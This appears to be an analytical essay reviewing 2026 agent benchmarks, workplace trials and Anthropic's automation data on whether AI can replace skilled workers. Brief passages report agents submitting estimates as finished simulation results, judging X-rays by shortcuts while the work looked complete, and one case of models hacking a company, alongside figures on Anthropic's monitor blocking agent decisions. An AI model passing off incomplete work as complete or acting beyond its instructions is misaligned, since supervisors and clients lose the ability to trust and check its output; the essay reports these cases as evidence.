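In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) at Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, tested agents on 480 tasks for banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Teams of professionals first acted out 33 client projects over five to ten days each, with one member playing the client. Each project produced an average of 166 files, including emails, chat messages, spreadsheets and slides. Experts then wrote tasks that required those files. In one short task, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from a share price in one file and earnings per share in another. Other experts tried 96 of the tasks and took an average of 1.37 hours per task.

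When the benchmark launched in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest full-pass rate, at 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 23.0%. Each agent tried each task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded all eight times on 13.4% of the tasks and never succeeded on 63.3%, so more than half of its successes came from tasks it got right every time. Google and OpenAI have released several stronger models since the launch.

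These rates probably understate how well the agents would do on ordinary work. The task writers could try drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then make the tasks harder. Those three models later scored about 18% each, while the two best agents were ones the writers had not used. That may be a coincidence, but a test tuned against particular models is likely to be hardest for those models. On the other hand, 422 of the tasks need only a written reply, and the leading agents did five to seven points worse when they had to create or edit a file, which professionals do all the time.

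The tasks in *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a newer test built for Surge AI, the maker of GDP.pdf, take much longer. There are 50 from healthcare and 80 from finance, and the professionals who wrote them estimated that the healthcare tasks take about 14 hours on average and the finance tasks 17. The requests are short, as they often are between colleagues, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval. Each comes with at least eight files, some of them irrelevant or out of date. The shortest healthcare request asks only for a brief document about a case, to be used at a hospital meeting on deaths and complications. The agent is not allowed to ask questions.

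Sometimes the request contains a mistake. In one task, an urgent-care clinician wants to send a patient home with a steroid for Bell's palsy, a usually temporary facial paralysis, and asks the agent to check the lab results first. But the chart mentions slightly slurred speech, and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, which together could mean a torn artery and a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning noted that the neck pain might have a vascular cause. It then included the line "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary" and concluded that discharge was reasonable. A Grok model with the same chart recommended holding the discharge for emergency tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the necessary medical knowledge but failed because it deferred to the clinician.

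Other agents calculated carefully from a wrong input. Qwen 3.8 Max had to compare the cost of processing cheques in-house with the cost of outsourcing. It counted electronic payments as printed cheques, which gave it 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138. Checking only the arithmetic would not have revealed this mistake, which led it to recommend outsourcing, the more expensive option for the firm.

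When Surge AI launched the ranking in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with full-pass rates of 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra reached 11.6% and 21.5%. The median of the 30 model set-ups was 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. The judge was an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and Finley and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with human experts. This is a gap in the evidence, because the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects was much too generous.

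### Projects that experts had already finished

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, built a broader test called *Agents' Last Exam*. Experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks to complete. The full collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from metalworking to radiology, and about 150 of them are public. Wherever possible, a script scores the model's result against the expert's. Only about 7% of the published task types need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions about an image or a text.

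In the June 2026 results, the full-pass rate and the mean score differed widely for two of the leading agents, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Claude Fable 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Set of tasks | Number | GPT-5.5: full pass | GPT-5.5: mean score | Fable 5: full pass | Fable 5: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach of current agents | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 34.3% | 63.4% |
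| Spread across all 55 fields | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Hardest | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| All tasks | | 24.0% | | 22.0% | |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall pass rate, at 24.0%. No agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks (2.6%) in the hardest set. On the tasks it failed, GPT-5.5 earned an average of about 43% of the marks in the easiest set but only 11% in the hardest, so most of its failures in the hardest set weren't near misses.

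GPT-5.5 scored 82% on the shorter command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, but its full-pass rate was 23.3% on the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* that run on the same kind of system.

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and found that in about three quarters of them the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. They conclude that agents lack knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out steps. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents rarely used it and wrote scripts instead. An employer wouldn't mind scripts that gave equally good results, but specialized programs often contain methods that a quick script leaves out.

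In one task, Opus 4.7 had to simulate how molten plastic fills a mould, so that a manufacturer could set the pressure and timing. It opened the right program and began entering the settings, but some of the values it submitted were its own estimates rather than results from a finished simulation, and it scored 0.48. In another task, it had to judge which of two readers had correctly marked a collapsed area of lung on each of nine chest X-rays. It looked closely at only a few of the images and decided the others using the coordinates of the markings and rules of thumb. It filled in every case in all three required tables, but scored 0.33. In both tasks the submitted work looked complete, so a supervisor might not notice that the model had skipped part of the professional work.

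### What one missed criterion means

One DAYJOB task shows how harsh a full-pass rule can be. A fund administrator is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund and asks whether there is any reason to hold them. Somebody has entered a share price of 261.2 South African cents as 261.2 rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. Suppose an agent finds the error and advises holding the reports, but says they can go out once somebody confirms that the price was in cents. One of the rubric's 20 criteria requires the hold to last until the price is corrected, so the agent's memo could meet the other 19, score 95% and still fail. Most managers who read the memo would correct the price anyway, so the error would not reach the client.

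Partial credit can mislead in the other direction. On the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors and recommended holding the reports, but missed the $25.7 million error. It must have failed at least the three criteria about that error, but it would have scored 85% if it met all the others. A manager who followed its advice and fixed the two smaller errors would still have sent the client badly wrong reports. Because the criteria all count equally, the percentage doesn't show how serious the agent's mistakes were.

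Relaxing the standard changes Claude Opus 5.5's results a great deal:

| Standard | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Misses at most one | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| Meets at least 90% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

The best of these rates for an employer to use depends on how easily someone can repair the near misses. Suppose a finance task takes a professional 16 hours and reviewing the agent's version takes three. If the firm discards the 76% of attempts that aren't perfect and has the professional start again, the average is 3 + 0.76 × 16 = 15.2 hours, a saving of only 5%. But 34% of all attempts are imperfect and still meet at least 90% of the criteria. If the professional can repair each of those in two hours, the average falls to 10.4 hours, and the firm saves 35%. The agent itself costs only $11.47 per finance attempt. The main uncertainty is whether three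 hours is enough to find what is wrong, since the reviewer doesn't have the rubric.

The number of criteria is another argument that strict grading understates how useful agents are. The median DAYJOB finance task has more than 57, so an agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 32% of the time. A careful professional might not do much better, but Finley and colleagues don't report how professionals score.

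*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to grade people and models in the same way on 100 office tasks that take a person 2.3 hours on average. The best model scored 17.91, but the human workers scored only 27.79, so a low score under a strict script doesn't by itself show that a model did badly compared with people. The test doesn't settle how frontier models compare with people, because its models came from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek and did not include the strongest from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The workers probably weren't senior professionals either, since the average task was worth about $7.

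*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that strict rubrics are fair. Its 130 tasks cover work that people in 35 occupations want to hand over to AI. Related criteria form a chain, and the agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion. The best agent scored 45.9%, but 95.4% of the chains were passed by at least one run of some agent, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the chains are achievable. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had already dropped every task on which the runs together passed 90% or less, so the figure was bound to be high. Different runs also passed different chains, so the figure doesn't show that anyone could pass all of them in one piece of work.

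The best argument for strict grading is that some nearly correct work is worthless. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam*, the agent writes the toolpath for a machine that cuts a solid part. The grading script simulates the cut and gives a zero if the cutter would collide with anything or gouge the part. Otherwise, 70% of the score depends on how much of the surface is within 0.3 mm of the correct shape, and 30% on how much is within 2 mm. A toolpath that shapes 99% of the part perfectly and then drives the cutter into a clamp could wreck the machine. Similarly, an authority may reject a filing over one wrong figure.

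Sun and colleagues call this scoring method gate-and-score. It seems better than counting every criterion equally because it separates errors that make the work useless from errors someone can fix. However, an expert has to decide beforehand which errors are fatal, and a script can check for a collision much more easily than for a missed diagnosis.

### When the work runs over several stages

Most of these tests give the agent all the material at the start and score what it hands in at the end, but real projects change while people are working on them. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recreates 11 professional projects that originally ran for weeks or months, including a refinancing, an audit and the processing of drug safety reports, with 150 subtasks in total. About two thirds of the files arrive after the project has started, and simulated clients and reviewers comment on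 the agent's submissions. The agent works with its own earlier files throughout, so any mistake it doesn't fix carries over into later subtasks.

An AI judge scores each subtask when the agent submits it and then scores the final package. The best of seven systems, running Claude Opus 5, averaged 79.8 points out of 100 on the subtasks but 65.0 on the final packages. GPT-5.6 Sol came close, with 63.7 on the final packages. All seven systems scored lower on the final packages than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. On one financial investigation of a company, Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the subtasks but scored 54.6 on the final package. The evaluation did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current agents may do better.

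Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since the judge also checks whether the final files agree with each other and whether the client can use them as a package. But that can't explain all of it, because the judge also reapplied some of the subtask criteria to the individual final files, and no system averaged more than 65.7 on this part. Those criteria may have been among the harder ones, but it looks as if many files that were good when the agent submitted them were wrong or out of date by the end.

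Individual failures support this. In the same financial investigation, the client corrected a payment planned for 2026 from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent running GLM 5.2 recorded the correction in a note but left the old amount in the schedule used for the calculations. In an interior design project, the client decided to replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers. The agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote down the new requirement, but its final list of decisions still included keeping the dressing table. In the audit, all seven systems dealt with the issues the reviewers raised, but only four updated the other files that the changes affected.

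A person can easily overlook this kind of error. Someone who reads the note about the 42.5 million will probably assume that the schedule is right. To confirm it, they would have to compare about ten final files with each other and with the client's messages, which takes much longer than checking each file when it arrives. If a firm lets agents do the separate stages and keeps a person to carry changes from one to the next, that person still does much of a project manager's job.

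Errors don't always carry over to later subtasks, though. In an investigation of suspicious transactions, Opus 5 failed to submit a required workbook and scored zero on the second subtask. During the third, it found that the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows of transactions. Its final score of 84.1 was the best on that project.

The AI judge is probably more trustworthy here than on the freelance projects. Experts checked 478 of its decisions and agreed with 93% of them, but all 478 were about one system's work on three projects. The whole test has only 11 projects, so small differences between the systems mean little.

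### Which occupations the tests cover

Until recently, most tests of agents were about programming. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues matched the tasks in 43 of these tests to US occupations. Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. By their estimate, 88% of the tasks in management are digital, as are about 70% of those in law and in architecture and engineering. Yet management made up only 1.4% of the test examples, law 0.3%, and architecture and engineering 0.7%. Wang and colleagues think researchers chose work that was convenient to test, with clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

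Newer tests fill some of these gaps. APEX-Agents covers corporate law and consulting, *Agents' Last Exam* includes engineering and manufacturing, and DAYJOB includes many of the common tasks in a hospital's back office, such as appealing an insurer's refusal to pay. But coverage is often thin. Many of the 55 fields in *Agents' Last Exam* have only one or two public tasks, far too few to judge whether an agent could work in that field.

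Sun and colleagues also limited their fields to work whose main results can be produced at a computer. Only 117 of the 867 detailed occupations in the US classification passed their first screening, which excluded most construction, repair and hands-on care. DAYJOB's healthcare tasks include discharge decisions and plans for intensive care, but the agent does them from files, without seeing a patient.

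Even in the professions these tests cover best, people spend much of the week on things the tests don't cover. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs, such as research, financial modelling and drafting. Meetings and other communication took up 28%, and the rest went mainly on learning and administration. By Amdahl's law, an agent that did all the core work instantly and perfectly would make these people about 1.9 times as productive. Many of them could still lose their jobs if clients didn't want more work done. But the core work also includes meeting clients and presenting to them, which the agents in APEX-Agents never had to do.

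## Experiments with workers

A banker who meets her own clients can have an AI agent build the financial model beforehand. How much this helps her depends on how well she instructs the agent, how long she takes to check its work, and what she does with the hours she gains. An experiment with real workers can measure these things, whereas a benchmark can't because it tests the agent without her.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead, because keen or able workers may take up a new tool first and might have done better anyway. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which workers get the AI, or which tasks they may use it for. If the trial is large enough, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

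Most trials compare people who have access to AI with people who don't. Because a person does the job in both groups, these trials measure augmentation and provide only indirect evidence about substitution. Fewer trials compare AI working alone with people, which is closer to the comparison an employer has to make before cutting a job.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and for nearly all of the 246 tasks a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor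 Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet.

In the trial, the average time per task was 19% longer with AI than without it. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The raw times differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI had looked slightly harder in the programmers' own forecasts. The 19% figure adjusts for this.

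Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait, and review the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to its code. Checking and repairing the AI's work took more time than the AI saved, and the same trade-off determines whether an agent is worth trying on a $600 project.

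These programmers were among the hardest to help, because they knew their code extremely well and their projects had strict standards. AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models were also weak by later standards. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour, and the trial's tasks took two hours on average. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is probably a more lasting finding than the slowdown. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

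### When nobody wants to work without AI

In August 2025, METR (2026) started a larger trial with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
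| Second trial, new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR writes the middle result as "a speedup of -18%", meaning that the returning programmers took less time with AI, although the minus sign can suggest a slowdown. But both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

The main problem was that programmers increasingly refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If a programmer had one such task and nine others that each took two hours without AI and 10% less with it, AI would cut the total time from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of more than half. If the programmer held back the long task, the measured saving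 would be 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured, though it can't tell how much larger. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The refusals show that programmers like working with AI, but they don't prove that it saves a lot of time. Many programmers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down.

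METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, distinguishing the speed of their work from its value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in value at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks that used to take too long to be worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher days by hand and matters little to the project. Doing such tasks faster doesn't allow an employer to reduce staff.

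Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents put the gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look up public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the programmers in METR's first trial. The respondents and the trial's programmers were different people, and only about 2% of those METR emailed took the survey, so neither group represents programmers in general.

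Records of what people did with AI have a similar weakness. METR (2026) estimated time savings from the coding transcripts of seven of its staff but cautioned that transcripts leave out the work people do without AI. Estimates based on them probably overstate the time saved on the whole job.

### Support staff and office workers

Novices may have more to gain than experts. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by online chat for a large software company. An AI tool followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could edit or ignore. Its makers had trained it on past conversations, marking those from top performers. With the tool, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, and people with two months' experience did as well with the tool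 as people with more than six months did without it. The best workers gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

Apart from a small randomised pilot, managers decided who got the tool and when, as the company introduced it in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The workers who eventually received it were already better, resolving 2.0 issues an hour beforehand compared with 1.7 for those who never received it. Afterwards they resolved 2.5. Comparing that with 1.7 would attribute a 47% gain to the tool, although part of that gap existed before they had it. Even the 25% rise from 2.0 to 2.5 includes whatever these workers would have learned anyway in those months.

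Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead arrived at their 15% estimate by comparing each worker's improvement with that of coworkers who didn't have the tool at the time, adjusting for experience. The estimate is right if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. This seems plausible, because when workers got the tool depended largely on the availability of places in small training sessions, but random assignment would have made the assumption much safer.

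With a 15% gain, the same number of issues takes 13% fewer hours. The data don't include hiring or wages, so they can't show whether the company used fewer people. The company might also have decided that experience was worth less, since the tool gave newcomers part of what they would otherwise have learned over several months.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial covering office work more broadly. The trial followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months in 2023 and 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, got access to Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Most of the research team worked for Microsoft. Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, an average that includes people who hardly used the tool. The average worker used it in 41% of the weeks, and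 usage ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another.

For workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31% of the time spent on email. They divide the 1.3 hours by the share of workers who became regular users because they had access, which must have been about 36%. This assumes that access saved no time for everyone else, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved some time.

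*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, a related analysis by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), found that people with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat sooner, so they didn't seem to save the time by neglecting their email. But the time they spent in meetings didn't change, and they wrote hardly any more documents than before, if any. Unlike changing how you handle email, shortening a meeting requires other people's cooperation.

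The trial recorded how people spent their time, not how much they achieved. If 31 people each save 1.3 hours a week, together they save about 40 hours, the equivalent of one full-time job. To cut that job, the firm would have to combine the time saved by 31 people who may work in different departments and have probably already found other uses for an extra quarter of an hour a day.

### Novices in a laboratory

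The support tool suggested wording for work done entirely through language. The closest evidence on whether a model can also guide novices through manual work comes from a biology laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models could give novices laboratory skills that they might misuse. Models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks on their own. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The participants' only training was a safety course and some practice with models.

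Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. A later, more informative analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they got stuck.

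The models thus probably gave a modest benefit, far smaller than the written tests would suggest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The benefit was limited partly because novices often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong, and models frequently gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most analysis. Experts, who need less help, would have caught more of these errors.

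### Clinicians and patients

Clinicians have the training that those novices lacked. In medical trials, the main question is how success is measured. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement from a randomised trial, but better reasoning doesn't always make patients healthier. Researchers often test reasoning with written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which findings to mention. This leaves out much of the work, such as a nurse on a surgical ward noticing that a patient has turned grey.

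Trials with real patients can measure health outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya, with 9,691 patients who enrolled between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are trained clinicians but not doctors, to use an electronic records system with or without a language model. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it.

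The adjusted estimate points the other way, with odds of failure about 23% lower with the model, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that a real benefit would be hard to detect. If the model prevented one failure in five, there would be only about 19 fewer among some 4,650 patients, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trial found no sign that the model harmed anyone, and it is good evidence against a large improvement in these patients' outcomes. Because clinical officers treated the patients in both groups, the trial has little bearing on whether a clinic could manage with fewer of them.

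Comparing a model alone with clinicians is harder to do fairly. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's and Gemini's recommendations for real patients with the physicians' decisions. The study was observational, so the models had no control over anyone's care. Such a comparison measures agreement with the physicians, so a model can't score better than they do. If a physician discharges a patient too early and the model would have kept the patient in, the disagreement counts against the model. To find out which is better, researchers would have to let a model discharge patients by itself and see what happened to them. Few hospitals would agree to that, which is one reason to expect direct contests between models and workers in jobs where a mistake does less harm.

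### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral chat instead. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, and the best persuader in their group stood to win £1,000.

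| Human persuaders | Points they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching may have helped them a little, but they still lost. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

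The fourth experiment measured charity donations, a result a client would pay for. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After chatting with one of them or with Claude Opus 4.6, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised 6.6p more per person than a neutral chat did, and the AI raised 21.3p more, an increase over three times as large.

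The AI won this contest without anyone correcting its messages, and the result didn't depend on experts preferring its style. This is much stronger evidence that AI can replace people who fundraise by text message than a trial of canvassers with an AI assistant would be. But canvassers in the street also have to get strangers to stop, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in the conversation. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a smaller decision than signing up for a monthly donation.

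The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new decisions to donate. The fading matters much more to a charity that depends on regular donors than to one that wants a single donation now.

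The need to check the AI's claims could bring back some of the workers it replaces. In the political conversations, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted its success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. A charity is responsible for what its fundraisers say, but if someone had to verify every claim before a message went out, the AI would lose the speed that made it persuasive.

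### Testing a job without the person

The persuasion experiments are unusual in including a group where the AI works alone. To inform an employer about substitution, a trial needs three groups: a person alone, a person with AI, and AI alone. Without the AI-only group, a large gain from AI could mean that the person and the AI work well together, or that the AI does nearly all the work and the person gets in the way. The second possibility is serious. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

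Trial results also become outdated quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model that programmers commonly used in METR's first trial. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had a time horizon about 12 times as long. A disappointing result from an old model is therefore weak evidence about a new one. A good result stays relevant for longer, since an employer could presumably get at least as much benefit from a newer tool. But it too becomes less relevant once everyone in the comparison group also uses AI or refuses to work without it.

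The building merchant could run a trial with three groups, assigning each invoice at random. Suppose a clerk with an agent spends two and a half minutes on each invoice and misses errors on 0.5% of them, while the agent alone takes none of the clerk's time and misses errors on 1.2%. On 400 invoices a month, removing the clerk would save about 17 hours and add about three errors. At £18 an hour, the saving outweighs the extra errors if each one costs less than about £107. The error rates would be hard to measure, though. The merchant would need about 2,700 invoices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.5% and 1.2%. Collecting that many for all three groups would take about 20 months, and by then the merchant would probably be using a different model.

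## Systems at work in software and research

Software companies gave agents a large part of their work without waiting for such trials. Google reported in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. It also reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. These figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the models. Even so, replacement has probably gone further in software and AI research than in any other skilled work.

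### What the percentages count

Anthropic's 80% is a share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the main version of a program. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a post that circulated online and wrongly claimed that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents".

The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much human work it has replaced. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand, and an AI agent now writes 80% of the code. If she writes 20 lines a day and the agent writes 80, it has taken over most of her typing. If she still writes 100 and the agent adds 400 lines of small tools that nobody would have paid for before, it has taken over none.

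The percentages also leave out the time people spend deciding what to build, instructing the agents and reading their output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code at Anthropic. The company describes this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26%, is meant to measure something closer to replacement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company examines internal records, such as Slack messages, and rates its research and development work on a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, no AI is involved. At level 3, the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no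 human in the loop.

In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. So a person still directed the AI closely for roughly two-thirds of the work.

A rating of "leads" doesn't show whether the result was good, how long the supervision took or how much the task mattered. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

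The estimate depends heavily on the definition. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports an older survey, from August 2025, in which 132 Anthropic engineers told the company that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones. Full delegation sounds stricter than "leads", yet six months later the index put less than 1% of the work at the "leads" level. Perhaps the engineers were counting small chores that hardly register in the index. The steep rise since February is good evidence that Claude now does more of the work with less direction, but 26% is not a reliable estimate of the work people have stopped doing.

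### Six agent hours for every human hour

Anthropic's staffing records bear more directly on what an employer wants to know. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) compares the company's employment records with data on its use of AI and draws on interviews with 17 employees. Two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic.

In March 2026, the combined working hours of all agents passed those of employees, Business Today reported. By August, the interactive agents alone, which employees direct, were working six hours for every human hour. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one.

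This does not mean that six workers have been replaced for each one employed. An agent can run for an hour and produce nothing useful, or it may do in minutes what takes a person a day. Interactive sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person's instruction, decision or approval. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* describes the six hours as active work only. If that is right, each human hour comes with about 30 hours of open sessions, 24 of them idle. Many of those idle hours presumably come from sessions left open overnight, which costs next to nothing.

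But people are struggling to keep up with their agents' output. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, and estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read it all. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." If employees don't read everything, some mistakes will get through.

Employees have responded by spending more of their effort managing agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures are shares of sessions, not of working time. Time in meetings also rose by a median of 20%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*.

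Agents have at times acted outside their instructions. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions one case, in which OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face. Such behavior means agents take more work to supervise, and Anthropic leaves most of that work to software. In August, its monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

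### What happened to output and hiring

Output per person rose in very different jobs between December 2025 and May 2026. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports the increases below.

| Employees | What Anthropic counted | Output per person, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Code commits (saved sets of changes) | 5.1 times |
| Data scientists | Data queries | 3.1 times |
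| Legal staff | Contracts processed | 3.1 times |
| Salespeople | Deals closed | 1.7 times |
| Recruiters | Hires | 1.4 times |
| Accounts-payable staff | Invoices processed | 1.4 times |

The biggest increases were in things an agent can produce in any quantity, like commits and queries. Deals and hires rose much less, because they require a customer or candidate to say yes. AI wasn't the only cause of the increases. A salesperson may close more deals because more people want the product.

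The last row is the building merchant's case. Someone who handles 1.4 times as many invoices needs about 71% of the time for each, so about three and a half clerks could do the work of five. The saving is real but modest for a company that makes some of the best models in the world and has reorganised its work around them. Part of it may also come from spare time the clerks had before the company grew.

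Wilmers and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from other changes by comparing 192 engineers who started using coding agents with 74 who didn't during the same period. The amount of code the first group produced rose sharply after they started. This method is better than comparing the whole company before and after, but the engineers weren't assigned at random. Some may have started using an agent just as they began a project that needed a lot of new code.

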